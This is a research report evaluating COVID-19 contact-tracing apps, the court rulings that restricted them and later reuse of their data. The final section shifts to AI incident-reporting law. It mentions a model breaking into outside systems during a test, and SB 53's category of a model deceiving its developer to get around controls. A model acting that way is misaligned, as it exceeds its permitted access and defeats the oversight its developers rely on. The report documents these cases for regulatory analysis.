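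Elers, Emery and colleagues (2024), in *Barriers to adopting digital contact tracing for COVID-19*, interviewed 34 people from or working with Māori, Pacific and disabled communities. Most had used the app. They described older relatives who could only text and make calls, and migrants without permanent residence who were afraid to give the government their details. A blind man could not find the posters he was supposed to scan. A woman in a wheelchair could not reach them, and she recalled staff watching her at the door and pressing her to scan, which she found humiliating. The paper alternative did little to help some disabled people, and the next visitor could read the phone numbers they wrote down.

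People like these, who cannot use a voluntary app, miss its warnings. If the app is also a condition of access, a guard may turn them away at the door, with no easy way to tell them apart from people who refused to use it.

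## Whether wider use made the apps more effective

Nearly everyone in Singapore had joined TraceTogether by April 2021, but a programme with that level of uptake can still prevent few infections. Two voluntary apps with similar uptake had very different results. The app for England and Wales probably prevented hundreds of thousands of cases in its first three months. In New South Wales, Australia's COVIDSafe found 17 contacts in six months whom interviewers had missed, and none of them became a case.

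### Two estimates for England and Wales

Wymant and colleagues studied the English and Welsh app from its launch on September 24, 2020, to the end of that year. About 560,000 users tested positive in that time, 72% of them agreed to warn their contacts, and the app sent about 1.7 million warnings. The team used two methods to estimate how many cases the app prevented.

The first method follows the warnings and multiplies five quantities:

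1. The number of warnings.
2. The share of recipients who were infected, about 6% judging by their later test results.
3. The share of an infected person's onward transmission that was still to come when the warning arrived.
4. How well recipients kept to quarantine.
5. The number of cases in the chain of infection that each prevented infection would have started.

The model's estimate was 284,000 cases averted. Only about 100,000 of the 1.7 million people warned (6%) were infected, so much of the total must come from later infections inferred using the model.

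The least certain input is how well people quarantined. In one set of UK surveys, 65% of people intended to follow the quarantine rules, but only 11% of those in quarantine said they had followed them properly. Another survey found adherence above 80%. The team's central scenario assumed that 45.5% of people notified quarantined perfectly and another 31% did so half as effectively, which together would prevent 61% as much transmission as perfect quarantine by everyone notified. Varying the assumptions gave a range of 108,000 to 450,000 cases averted.

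The second method compares areas and does not use the warnings. In the middle half of the 338 local authority areas of England and Wales, uptake was between 24% and 32%. The team compared each area with neighbouring areas that had similar numbers of cases per head before the launch, and adjusted for poverty, local economic output and how rural the area was. Each extra percentage point of uptake was associated with 2.3% fewer cases, compared with 0.8% under the first method. Assuming the app had no benefit below 15% uptake, the team estimated that it averted 594,000 cases, with a range of 317,000 to 914,000.

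England and Wales recorded 1.9 million cases in the period, so the app cut the total by about 13% on the first estimate and 24% on the second.

The second estimate may be higher because of confounding. Areas with many users were richer and more rural, and their residents may also have been more careful about masks and distancing. Uptake was also associated with case numbers from before the launch, which the app could not have affected. Grouping areas by their earlier case numbers removed that association but could not rule out differences in behaviour that emerged during the autumn. The first estimate may be too low because it counts only what people did after a warning, and some users may have kept their distance all along because they knew the app was monitoring it. Wymant and colleagues think the truth most likely lies between the two. The lower figure is safer for judging the warnings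 themselves.

App users may not have been more careful than other people. *Adaptation and Utilization of a Postmarket Evaluation Model for Digital Contact Tracing* (Cevasco and Roess, 2023) reports on an American survey in which 62% of app users visited friends and family every week, compared with about 45% of people who had no interest in an app. Users were also less likely to wear masks. If British users behaved the same way, the comparison between areas would understate the app's effect.

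A software update provides a further test. *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales* (Kendall, Tsallis and colleagues, 2023) reports that a version released on October 29, 2020 sent 2.9 times as many warnings per infected user. The estimated effect of each point of uptake then rose 2.8-fold under the first method and 2.4-fold under the second. The first method multiplies by the number of warnings, so its rise was almost automatic. The second method doesn't use the warnings, so its rise is evidence that the app was preventing cases. That evidence is not conclusive, because a national lockdown began at about the same time. One of the team's alternative analyses, which matched areas in pairs, also found a larger effect before the update than after it. Several of the researchers had advised the health department on the app or worked for its contractors.

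### The app's first year

For the year to September 2021, Kendall and colleagues estimated that the app averted about a million cases (450,000 to 1.4 million), 44,000 hospital cases and 9,600 deaths. They could use only the first method because, by spring 2021, increased travel between areas and immunity from vaccines and earlier infections would have distorted a comparison of neighbouring areas.

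They also lowered the estimate of active users from 28% of the population to 23%, or 13.5 million people, based on more reliable data that the app began to send in December 2020. Over the year, between 71% and 88% of active users had contact tracing switched on.

In spring 2021, visitors to some venues, such as pubs and restaurants, had to leave their details, and scanning a code with the app was a convenient way to do it. This rule seems to have attracted users, and the number of active users reached 18 million in early July. But the number with contact tracing switched on never went above 13.9 million. Many of the people who had started using the app to check in at venues neither sent nor received warnings.

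The warnings were reasonably well targeted. Throughout the year, users who had recently received one had higher odds of testing positive than users who had not. The odds ratio peaked at 77 in May 2021, when the virus was rare, and never fell below 2.4. It was lower when infections were common, mainly because many people without a warning were also catching the virus. Most people who received a warning were not infected, but the same is true of people contacted by human tracers. In late 2020 and early 2021, about 6.9% of the close contacts British tracers identified became cases, similar to the app's 6%.

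### Why COVIDSafe found so few contacts

COVIDSafe was a centralised app, and health workers checked each patient's list of suggested contacts before calling anyone. In *Effectiveness of digital contact tracing for COVID-19 in New South Wales, Australia*, Vogt, Haire and colleagues (2021) followed every eligible case in the state between May and November 2020.

| Stage | Patients |
|---|---|
| Caught the virus in Australia and were over 12 | 619 |
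| Used the app while infectious | 137 |
| Had data that health workers looked at | 92 |
| Had at least one contact suggested by the app | 32 |
| Had at least one suggestion that was a genuine close contact | 20 |
| Had at least one close contact whom interviewers had missed | 4 |

The app suggested 205 contacts, and health workers judged that 79 of them (39%) were close contacts. Interviewers had already found 62 of these. The remaining 17 made up 0.07% of the state's 25,300 close contacts. None of the 17 became a case, which is partly luck. If each had had a 6% chance of infection, as in England and Wales, there would have been a 35% chance that none were infected.

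The other 126 suggestions were false contacts. They included neighbours in blocks of flats, office workers in adjacent rooms, diners in neighbouring restaurants, and people waiting in separate cars at a testing site. Bluetooth signals can pass through walls and car doors that block the virus.

The app also missed most of the people it should have recorded. Vogt and colleagues estimated that it detected 15% of close contacts who had the app, assuming that contacts were as likely as patients to have it. Apple's limits on Bluetooth made COVIDSafe unreliable on locked iPhones. On Android phones it needed location services switched on, although it did not record locations. Abt Associates' *Evaluation of the Operation and Effectiveness of COVIDSafe* (2021), which the Australian government commissioned, reports that the app logged encounters only if they were within about 1.5 metres and at least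 one of them lasted 15 minutes. The app could therefore miss people who had spent hours across a badly ventilated room from a patient.

Privacy rules prevented health workers from downloading the list, so they read names off a screen, compared them with their own records and typed in anything new. They could not tell patients which names the app had suggested, which made it harder to help patients remember their contacts. They mostly used the app as a final check after the interview, and a long list sometimes delayed calls to real contacts.

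Results elsewhere in Australia were no better. In Victoria, 1,833 patients said they had used the app. It found no contacts that interviewers had missed, although people met few strangers during the strict lockdown. In Queensland, fewer than five patients had used it.

Abt Associates estimated that COVIDSafe identified 1.3% of close contacts in New South Wales, rather than 0.3%, because federal data listed 837 contacts suggested by the app, while the state had counted 205. It could not explain the difference between the two counts. It also describes a case in which app data revealed a venue visit that a patient hadn't mentioned. Health workers used the venue's sign-in list to send 544 people into quarantine, and two of them tested positive. Vogt and colleagues concluded that the app had prevented no public exposure, possibly because they counted only contacts the app itself had named, which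 would leave out people found through the sign-in list.

Low uptake was part of the problem, and Vogt and colleagues think it might have been enough to prevent COVIDSafe from making a substantial contribution. But 22% of patients had used it, close to the 23% of the population who used the app in England and Wales. If a mandate had led everyone in New South Wales to use COVIDSafe, and its results had grown with the square of uptake, it would have found about 350 contacts whom interviewers had missed, or 1.4% of the total. Health workers would also have had to rule out about 2,600 false contacts.

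New South Wales also had less need of an app. *Learning from the initial deployment of digital contact tracing apps* (Poletto and Boëlle, 2022) notes that interviewers there found more than 40 close contacts per case, while those in the UK found fewer than two. It adds that COVIDSafe probably lost an app's main advantage, speed, because staff checked every contact it suggested.

### Simulated infections on La Gomera

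Spain tested its app, Radar COVID, before the national launch. *A population-based controlled experiment assessing the epidemiological impact of digital contact tracing* (Rodríguez, Graña and colleagues, 2021) describes the trial, which took place in a town of about 10,000 people, the main one on La Gomera in the Canary Islands. After a publicity campaign in the summer of 2020, the researchers assigned simulated infections to 349 volunteers, gave them codes to enter in the app, and tracked the warnings that followed.

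An estimated one-third or more of the population installed the app. About 64% of the people who received a code entered it, nearly all of them within a day. Only 10% of those warned called the health line as instructed, on average 2.35 days after the "patient" had entered the code. Between 23% and 39% of contacts, depending on the survey, were strangers to the "patient", and an interviewer would have had little chance of finding them.

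The trial was "controlled" in that the researchers decided who had a simulated infection and when. It had no comparison group without the app and no real virus, so it could show whether the app worked but not how many infections it would prevent. People may also have been less likely to call about an infection they knew might be simulated.

Its most useful result came from recalibrating how the app judged distance from Bluetooth signals. In the first outbreaks, the app detected about 1.5 contacts per infected person. After the team recalibrated it on July 15, the figure rose about fourfold, to 6.3. Doubling the number of users would have had about the same effect on recorded contacts if people mixed at random.

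### North American estimates from the same model

In Washington State, where about 23% of the population used the system, Elder, Arrouzet and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of the effectiveness of Washington State's digital COVID-19 exposure notification system*, estimated that it averted 64,000 cases in the year to February 2022. The state recorded 1.1 million cases in that time. The estimate uses the same five steps as the British one. Taking average values for the Omicron wave that winter:

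- Phones showed 899,000 warnings.
- About 2.2% of recipients were infected, which makes 19,800 people.
- If 56% of them quarantined, as a survey of users suggested, that makes 11,100.
- The warning came early enough to prevent about 53% of their onward infections, or 5,900 cases.
- Each of those cases would have begun a chain averaging seven cases, for a total of about 41,000.

Over the whole year, the system directly prevented an estimated 8,700 infections. The other 55,000 or so in the estimate come from assumed chains of transmission. The published range for the total, 35,000 to 92,000, reflects only different assumptions about quarantine, so the true uncertainty is wider.

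Washington's figures also show why an app can be valuable when case numbers are very high. In four weeks around the Omicron peak, the state recorded 201,000 cases. Its contact tracers interviewed 8,200 patients and 2,300 contacts, while the exposure notification system sent 236,000 warnings. Many of the warnings will have gone to people who were not infected, but tracers were not going to call most patients' contacts.

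*The epidemiological impact of the Canadian COVID Alert app* (Sun, Shaw and colleagues, 2022) applied the model to six provinces between March and July 2021. Its figures allow a rough check on whether the effect rose with uptake.

| Province | Share of population using the app | Recorded cases | Warnings per 100 cases | Estimated cases averted per 100 recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newfoundland and Labrador | 22.8% | 439 | 128 | 39–68 |
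| Nova Scotia | 12.9% | 4,227 | 30 | 5.5–9.5 |
| Ontario | 9.7% | 244,900 | 23 | 1.9–3.2 |
| Manitoba | 9.0% | 25,078 | 22 | 2.6–4.6 |
| Quebec | 7.9% | 87,168 | 5 | 0.4–0.7 |
| Saskatchewan | 6.5% | 20,403 | 16 | 1.5–2.6 |

Newfoundland and Labrador had 2.4 times Ontario's uptake and 5.7 times as many warnings per case, which is close to what the p² rule predicts. But the province had only 439 cases. At the assumed infection rate of 5% or 6%, its 564 warnings reached about 30 infected people, and the estimate of 172 to 298 cases averted depends on those roughly 30 people. Quebec had higher uptake than Saskatchewan but only a third as many warnings per case. This may be partly because the provinces had different procedures for giving patients the code they needed to send a warning. Across all six provinces, the app averted the equivalent of 1.6% to 2.9% of recorded cases.

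These studies do not independently confirm the British result. Sun and colleagues could not measure how many recipients were infected or how well they quarantined, so they borrowed plausible values from the British study and an earlier one in Washington. *Defining Key Performance Indicators for the California COVID-19 Exposure Notification System* applies the British figure of 0.79% fewer cases per percentage point of uptake directly to California. If the British model overstates the effect, these studies probably do too.

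### Compulsory systems without a comparison group

The effects of the compulsory systems are harder to isolate, even though these systems should be the best test of whether very wide use prevents more infections. Israel's internal security service used phone location data to identify people who had been near a patient, and South Korean officials combined phone, card and camera records with interviews. Neither system depended on people installing an app, so researchers could not compare areas with different levels of uptake, as Wymant and colleagues did.

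One measure is the share of confirmed cases that phone data flagged first. This overstates the benefit if an interviewer would have reached the same people a day later. It also leaves out false alerts, which are likely to be a serious problem with location data. In New South Wales, Bluetooth wrongly registered people in adjacent rooms as contacts, and location data from a mobile network is usually much less precise. A fair evaluation would measure how many additional infected people the system found, how much earlier it found them, and how many uninfected people it sent into quarantine by mistake.

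Even with those figures, it would be hard to tell how much the tracking reduced the epidemic. South Korea also tested widely, quarantined contacts and controlled its borders, and any of these measures could have caused a drop in cases after the authorities traced someone. *A methodology for evaluating digital contact tracing apps* simulates centralised systems modelled on China's and South Korea's. The simulations can show what such systems might achieve under stated assumptions, but they don't measure the effect of the real ones.

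*Performance of Digital Contact Tracing Tools for COVID-19 Response in Singapore* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2020) compared TraceTogether with wearable location tags in a hospital. *Systematic scoping review of the implementation, adoption, use, and effectiveness* reports that 18 physicians tried both over ten days in May 2020, and that TraceTogether detected none of the contacts in the medical records, while the tags detected 97%. This was a small test of an early version, before Singapore introduced its tokens, so it provides little evidence about the later programme. But it shows that a government could have required everyone to carry an app that recorded almost nothing.

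The later upload data collected by Chow and colleagues show how often health workers had a patient's records, but not how many infections this prevented. By then Singapore also had vaccines, masks and border controls.

*Digital Contact Tracing in Aotearoa New Zealand* cites a review in which 60% of studies found digital contact tracing effective, but "effective" could mean that it reduced infections, worked technically or succeeded with its users, so the figure does not show how many studies found a reduction in infections.

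### How much uptake mattered beside the other steps

The clearest breakdown comes from a voluntary app at a Belgian university. Geenen, Raymenants and colleagues (2023), in *Individual level analysis of digital proximity tracing for COVID-19 in Belgium*, questioned infected students in Leuven and their contacts between October 2021 and January 2022. They found that:

- 46% of infected students used the app.
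- 49% of those users authorised a warning.
- 45% of their contacts used the app.
- 43% of those contacts received the warning.

Multiplying these gives 4.3%, the share of exposed contacts whom the app warned. Human tracers identified 616 infected contacts. The app warned at most 60, and only 19 of these had neither symptoms nor a call from a tracer. The warnings arrived an average of 1.2 days after the patient's test result, although people often describe such apps as instantaneous.

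If every student had used the app and nothing else had changed, it would have warned 21% of contacts (0.49 × 0.43). If uptake had stayed the same but every infected user had authorised a warning and every warning had arrived, it would also have warned 21% (0.46 × 0.45). In Leuven, low uptake and failures among existing users therefore reduced the share of contacts warned by about the same amount. The last of the four percentages comes from only 40 people, so the exact balance between the two is uncertain.

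The same calculation gives a rough estimate for Singapore, where Chow and colleagues found a registration rate of 93% and an upload rate of 52% among patients. If 90% of the patients' contacts also took part and the devices detected contacts as well as the phones in Leuven did, the programme would have identified about 19% of contacts. This is more than four times the Leuven figure, but the programme would still have missed about four in five contacts.

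Detection varied greatly between programmes. *Nationwide rollout reveals efficacy of epidemic control through digital contact tracing* reports the highest figure, for Norway's first app. It also estimates that at least 11% of high-risk contacts were chance encounters that human tracers would probably have missed.

| Place | Contacts detected | Basis of the figure | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
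| Norway | Over 80% | Measurements of the first app, assuming equal numbers of iPhones and Android phones | *Nationwide rollout* |
| Zurich | 58% | Survey of patients and contacts, who used the app more than the general population | Geenen and colleagues |
| Leuven | 43% | 17 of 40 contacts who used the app | Geenen and colleagues |
| New South Wales | 15% | 35 of an estimated 236 contacts who used the app | Vogt and colleagues |
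| Singapore hospital | 0% | Medical records, with 18 physicians | *Systematic scoping review* |

The researchers defined a contact differently, so small differences in this table mean little. But the gap between 15% and 80% is about as large as the gap in uptake between a typical voluntary app and a compulsory one.

The British data support wider use more strongly. Wymant and colleagues calculated that 20 more percentage points of uptake would have cut cases in November and December 2020 by a further 24% under their first method and 42% under their second. Under the first method, getting test results a day sooner would have cut cases by about 4%, and raising adherence to quarantine by 20 points would have cut them by about 7%, as would sending warnings after a positive test without asking the patient again. This comparison somewhat favours uptake, because 20 more points would have increased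 the number of users by 70% but effective quarantine by only a third. Even so, in a programme that already worked, adding users looks like the most promising improvement.

It is much less certain that the benefit would have kept growing at the same rate up to Singapore's level of uptake. Few areas of England and Wales had uptake far from 30%, and a straight line and a squared relationship fitted the data about equally well, but they give very different predictions at 80% or 90% uptake.

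Compulsory installation would therefore have helped most in a place like England in late 2020, which had many infections, overstretched tracers and an app that sent warnings automatically. It would have achieved very little in New South Wales that year. Even in England, the benefit would have depended on whether the extra users stayed at home after a warning. Wymant and colleagues name higher uptake and material support for people in quarantine as the surest ways to make the programme more effective.

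## What courts, regulators and later uses of the data did to the programmes

Norway's first app, Smittestopp, had the highest detection rate of the apps compared above but lasted two months. In June 2020 the country's data protection authority announced that it intended to ban the app, and the public health institute stopped collecting data. Courts in several other countries restricted contact-tracing programmes, and in a few places officials used the data for purposes unrelated to the virus.

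The judges and regulators mostly asked whether parliament had authorised the measure by statute, whether the state of the epidemic made it necessary, whether a milder measure would work, and whether it was limited in time. They rarely ended contact tracing altogether, and more often required a clearer law or tighter limits.

### Israel's security service

Israel's programme used the Shin Bet, the country's internal security service, which has a nationwide database of phone records. *Ben Meir v. Prime Minister*, the Israeli Supreme Court's ruling of April 2020, describes the procedure. The health ministry gave the Shin Bet a patient's name, identity number and phone number. The Shin Bet returned the patient's movements over the previous 14 days and the names and phone numbers of people who had been near the patient for more than 15 minutes. Those people then received a text message telling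 them to isolate.

The legal basis for the Shin Bet's tracking changed several times. Cahane (2021), in *The Collapsed Bridge Loan*, reports that Israel's state comptroller later found no legal basis for the first uses, around March 8, 2020. The government issued emergency regulations a week later. At the end of March it switched to a clause in the Shin Bet's statute that let the government, with a parliamentary committee's approval, give the service extra tasks to protect "essential national security interests".

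In *Ben Meir*, Chief Justice Esther Hayut held that that clause could cover an epidemic, but only while there was a severe and imminent danger and no time to develop a more suitable alternative. The situation in March had met that test. By late April, parliament had had several weeks to debate the matter, so the urgency no longer excused the lack of a specific law. To continue after April 30, the government had to start passing a temporary statute, and the court would allow a few more weeks for that.

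The government had also let the police check phone locations to enforce isolation, and had introduced a bill to continue the checks. After a parliamentary committee held four meetings with privacy and public health experts, the government put the bill on hold and the checks ended. Hayut cited this as an example of the value of a full debate in parliament.

Hayut called the invasion of privacy by the Shin Bet particularly severe, because a secret service was tracking people who meant the state no harm, without their consent. The court did not need to decide whether the tracking was proportionate, but she told the government to keep looking for a transparent and voluntary alternative. To protect journalists' sources, the court let infected journalists refuse the tracking and instead go through an ordinary interview and promise to warn any sources they had met.

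Parliament passed the required law in July 2020. It allowed tracking only if there was no suitable alternative, for renewable periods of up to 21 days. Four civil society groups challenged it, and the court ruled again in March 2021, by six votes to one according to *The legality of using surveillance technology*, from Israel's mission in Geneva. Verfassungsblog's *Tracking Citizens* (2021) explains that the judges left the law in force but objected to how the government had used it. Ministers had kept renewing the authorisation without properly considering that Israel now had more human contact tracers and was vaccinating its population. The ruling was narrower than the order to end the programme that Michigan Public (2021) reported.

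From mid-March 2021, the Shin Bet could track only patients who refused to tell health workers where they had been or whom they had met. Most patients could therefore avoid surveillance by answering questions. The judges also objected to the system's inaccuracy. Officials who examined its isolation messages found about 40% of them unjustified, in some cases because the system had treated people on different floors of a building as close contacts. The judges were also troubled by how long the tracking had gone on, writing in a passage quoted by Ynetnews that after a year it was no longer a short-term event but "a worrying practice".

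The law expired in July 2021, but that November the government revived the tracking for suspected carriers of the Omicron variant, using emergency regulations that lasted five days. The court rejected a challenge on the last day. According to Cyprus Mail's *Israel's top court rejects petition against Omicron phone tracking* (2021), the judges cited uncertainty about the variant and the measure's short duration. They also relied on classified evidence of the system's effectiveness, which the petitioners could not see or dispute. The government let the regulations lapse anyway. It gave professional reasons, but Cahane thinks the real reason was opposition in parliament. If he is right, the requirement for a statute restrained the government even though it had just won in court.

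### Phone data in Slovakia

In March 2020 Slovakia's parliament required phone companies to store identification and location data on almost everyone with a mobile phone for as long as the health emergency lasted. According to the Slovak National Centre for Human Rights' *Report on the Observance of Human Rights* (2021), the data included names, home addresses, phone numbers, and where each phone had been and when. The public health authority could obtain them by written request.

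A group of 34 members of parliament challenged the law, and in May the Constitutional Court suspended parts of it until it could give a full ruling. The Slovak Constitutional Court's *PL. ÚS 13/2020* (2020) treats the law's three purposes differently:

- **Anonymous statistics.** The petitioners did not object to these, and the court left the provision alone.
- **Sending people messages about new health measures.** Phone companies could go on collecting the data this required, but the health authority lost access to it, because the companies could send the messages themselves.
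- **Identifying users to protect "life and health".** The court suspended this provision entirely because it was too vague for anyone to predict how officials would use it.

The authorities had told the court that they planned to launch an app, obtain data on people returning from high-risk countries and, during interviews, show consenting patients a map of their own movements. The law gave them far more power than these fairly modest plans seemed to require.

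The Slovak Constitutional Court listed the missing safeguards, including independent supervision, a fixed time for deletion and a duty to inform the people concerned. Its *Press Release N. 22/2020* (2020) adds that these had to be in the statute itself, because the government could at any time change or remove safeguards that were only in a ministry's rules.

Reuters reported at the time that the ruling's effect on the law was unclear. In July the government approved a much narrower bill, described in TASR's *Gov't to Introduce €5,000 Fines for Quarantine Dodgers*. The bill covered the phone numbers of customers who were texted because they were in a high-risk country and who then returned to Slovakia.

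### Consent in India

India's government repeatedly told judges that Aarogya Setu was voluntary, although its own guidelines had called for everyone in containment zones to have the app. In May 2020 it softened an order requiring the app at workplaces, which was already being challenged in the Kerala High Court. In a separate case, the Karnataka High Court ruled in October that, without legislation, no public body could refuse someone a service only because they did not have the app. Its interim order the following January, *Writ Petition No. 7483 of 2020* (2021), accepted the government's assurance that it would not refuse services on that ground. This turned a disputed claim into a commitment that people could rely on in court, but it covered only government services, so private employers could still insist on the app.

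The petitioner, Anivar Aravind, also asked the court to stop the app and all use of its data, but the judges refused. Their provisional view was that users had given informed consent to everything described in the privacy policy, because they could read it before tapping "I agree" and had two chances to withdraw before entering their personal details.

A data-sharing protocol from May 2020 allowed the agency running the app to give health data to state governments and public health institutions, and anonymised data to outside researchers. The app's terms and privacy policy did not mention the protocol. Nobody had shown that the officials who issued it had the legal power to do so, or that anyone had tested the anonymisation. The court therefore barred sharing under the protocol without users' informed consent.

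The court set a low standard for consent. The EDPB would have required users to accept each purpose separately, and a worker whose employer insisted on the app was hardly free to refuse. Even so, the order limited the government to what it had told users it would do. The available figures count downloads, so there is no good measure of whether the order changed how many people used the app.

### South Korea's existing law

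South Korea already had a statute allowing officials to collect personal data during outbreaks, and had expanded those powers after a 2015 epidemic of MERS, another coronavirus disease. In May 2020, after an outbreak in the nightclubs of Itaewon, a district of Seoul, the authorities asked phone companies for records from nearby masts. They used these to identify more than 10,000 people who had spent at least half an hour in the area late at night during a period of about two weeks. Officials messaged them to ask them to take a test. Many had been nowhere near an infected person, because the masts also served the surrounding streets and restaurants.

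One of the people contacted brought a case, which the Constitutional Court decided in April 2024. It dismissed the challenge to the data collection, which had ended long before, and unanimously upheld the statute. The judges gave weight to the statute's limits, which allowed officials to use the data only for disease control and required them to inform the people concerned and destroy the data once the work was finished.

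These are among the safeguards the Slovak court found missing, so the two rulings differ less than their results suggest. The four-year delay is a greater weakness, because by the time the court ruled, the people whose records the state had collected could gain very little from winning.

### A voluntary app that broke the rules

Norway's Smittestopp app was voluntary, but it recorded GPS locations as well as Bluetooth contacts and sent both to a central server. The public health institute planned to use the data for contact tracing and to study how people moved around.

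The data protection authority considered this disproportionate for several reasons. Norway had few infections by June. Only about 600,000 people were actively using the app, so it was unlikely to find many contacts. It was also still being tested in a few municipalities. The institute had not shown why it needed GPS as well as Bluetooth, and users could not agree to contact tracing without also agreeing to the research.

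The institute disagreed and warned that stopping would leave Norway less prepared for a new wave, but it halted collection on June 15 and deleted the data. It later commissioned a new app based on the Apple and Google system, and the app launched in December 2020.

The authority treated low uptake as a legal problem, since an intrusion is harder to justify when it achieves little. This can make a voluntary app hard to justify at first, because it has to collect data from its early users before it has enough of them to be effective. Making Smittestopp compulsory would not have solved the legal problem, because the app would still have recorded locations it did not need, and from many more people.

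### When officials wanted the data for something else

In *Ben Meir*, Deputy President Hanan Melcer proposed that any future law keep contact-tracing data out of criminal investigations and trials. Singapore had no such rule. Its government had told users that TraceTogether data would be used only for contact tracing. But on January 4, 2021, a minister told parliament that the police could obtain it under the Criminal Procedure Code, which gives them broad powers to demand evidence. They had already used this power in a murder case.

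The government apologised for the misleading assurance and in February passed a law that let police access the data only to investigate seven categories of serious crime, including murder, terrorism and kidnapping. An official who misused the data could face up to two years in prison. Ministers argued that it would be wrong to deny the police evidence that could help solve a grave crime. That argument is reasonable, but the state could make it about almost any database, and people had joined on the understanding that it would not apply to this one.

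Very few people formally left the programme after the disclosure. Uptake rose from just over 70% to about 90% by the end of April, as the entry rule approached. Nobody knows how many more people might have joined without the disclosure.

German police obtained check-in data that the law allowed to be used only for contact tracing. The data came from Luca, a privately run app that visitors used to check in at restaurants and events. Luca encrypted each visitor's details so that a health office could read them only if the venue also agreed to release them. In late 2021, police in Mainz were looking for witnesses to a man's fatal fall outside a restaurant. The local health office created a fictitious infection case, the restaurant released its records, and the police received the contact details of 21 guests. The prosecutors apologised after journalists revealed the case in January 2022.

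Luca's encryption worked as designed, but it relied on the health office to request data only for real infections. Germany's official Corona-Warn-App, which was decentralised, offered no similar opportunity to request data for other purposes.

Politicians called on people to delete Luca, and several German states let their contracts with the company lapse that spring. The states had other reasons too, since health offices overwhelmed by Omicron had largely stopped tracing restaurant guests. No reliable figures show how much the Mainz case affected Luca's use and how much this change did.

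In China, officials misused the health code system's power to restrict movement. In 2022 several rural banks in Henan province froze customers' deposits, and some customers travelled to Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, to demand their money. Many found that their health codes had turned red, which could send them into quarantine, although they had no known exposure to the virus. An official inquiry found that city officials had ordered red codes for 1,317 depositors, 871 of whom had not come to the city and had only scanned its code from elsewhere. The authorities disciplined five officials.

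No published figures show whether people used the health code less afterwards. Even if they trusted it less, most could not do without it.

The Ada Lovelace Institute also lists the United States among the countries where data from contact-tracing apps was reused, in that case sold to third parties for commercial purposes.

### Laws that limited the state in advance

Australia amended its Privacy Act in May 2020, within weeks of launching COVIDSafe, to make it a crime to require anyone to download or use the app. An employer could not dismiss a worker for refusing it, and a shop could not turn a customer away. The maximum penalty was five years in prison. The amendment also prohibited using app data for ordinary police investigations, transferring stored data abroad and decrypting records on a user's phone.

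These protections were among the strongest anywhere, but most Australians still did not use COVIDSafe, and legal guarantees could not make the app find more contacts.

The Act also covered only COVIDSafe, so it did not protect data from the separate state apps that Australians used to check in at venues. Those apps became far more important to contact tracing. In Western Australia, police obtained check-in data for criminal investigations, including a murder investigation, although the state government had assured people that the data was only for contact tracing. The state parliament banned the practice in June 2021.

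Switzerland wrote protections for users of its SwissCovid app into its Epidemics Act in June 2020, before the app's national launch. Use had to be voluntary, and neither the authorities nor private businesses could reward people for using the app or penalise them for refusing. The app could not collect locations, and the government had to publish the source code. Contact records had to stay on users' phones, so a later government could not have moved them to a central database without changing the law.

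### Expiry and deletion

Several governments set end dates and then extended them. Israel's 2020 law was due to expire in January 2021, but it continued automatically because parliament had dissolved. Verfassungsblog notes that the government also renewed its 21-day authorisations almost routinely. India extended its data-sharing protocol for another six months. Italy's original decree required its app to shut down by the end of 2020, but extensions kept it running until the end of 2022. These extensions were not necessarily abuses, because the pandemic had lasted longer than expected. But an end date protects people only if someone has to make a fresh case for continuing, and in 2021 Israel's government failed to make a convincing one.

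| Programme | How it ended | What happened to the data |
|---|---|---|
| Israel, Shin Bet tracking | Law expired in July 2021; five-day revival ended that December | The service's phone database predates the pandemic and outlasted the programme |
| Slovakia, phone company data | Court suspended the health authority's access in May 2020 | The original law let the authority keep data until December 31, 2020 at the latest |
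| India, Aarogya Setu | Government turned it into a health data and digital identity system | Government said in 2023 that it had deleted the contact-tracing data |
| South Korea, phone and card records | Emergency use ended, but the legal power remains | Officials must destroy data when the work is finished |
| Norway, first Smittestopp | Institute stopped collection in June 2020 | Institute deleted it |
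| Singapore, TraceTogether | Government closed it in February 2023 | Government deleted it, except for records from the murder case |
| Germany, Luca | Company ended contact tracing in 2022 | German law required deletion after four weeks |
| China, health codes | Most places stopped requiring them in December 2022 | Some local authorities promised deletion; practice varied |
| Australia, COVIDSafe | Government closed it in August 2022 | The Act required deletion of the central store |
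| Switzerland, SwissCovid | Government switched it off in April 2022 | Phones deleted contact records after 14 days |

Outsiders could check some of these deletions more easily than others. Swiss programmers could read the app's published code, and users could remove the app and its records themselves. With a central database, the public mostly has to trust the government or an independent inspector, because outsiders cannot tell whether a copy remains.

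## Compulsory and voluntary reporting of AI incidents

When an AI model does something it should not, the developer's own logs are usually the fullest record of it. In August 2026 Anthropic discovered from its logs that one of its models had broken into outside computer systems during a test in January. The EU and California already required developers to report certain incidents, but their deadlines start only when the company learns of one. A company that does not read its logs can therefore overlook an incident for months without missing a deadline.

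### What each regime requires

The EU AI Act places detailed duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants. Five of its articles deal with records and incidents:

- Article 12: the system must be able to log events automatically throughout its working life.
- Article 19: the provider must keep the logs it controls for at least six months.
- Article 26: a business that uses the system must also keep its logs for at least six months, monitor how the system works, and tell the provider and the authorities about any serious incident.
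- Article 72: the provider must go on collecting and analysing data about the system's performance after it reaches the market.
- Article 73: the provider must report serious incidents to the national authority and investigate them.

Most of this has little practical effect yet. In May 2026 negotiators for the EU's governments and Parliament agreed to postpone the main rules on high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The chapter containing Articles 72 and 73 kept its original date, but those articles concern the same systems, so they have almost nothing to apply to until the postponed rules take effect.

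Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". The European Commission gained the power to fine them in August 2026. A code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, sets specific reporting deadlines of two to 15 days. It allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, a category that the Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't mention. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that refuse to sign must still report serious incidents.

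Sidhu and colleagues list four kinds of critical safety incident covered by California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. Three involve harm that has already happened: someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and people are injured or killed, the developer loses control of a model with the same result, or a catastrophic risk materialises. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Only the fourth kind counts before anyone is harmed. It occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

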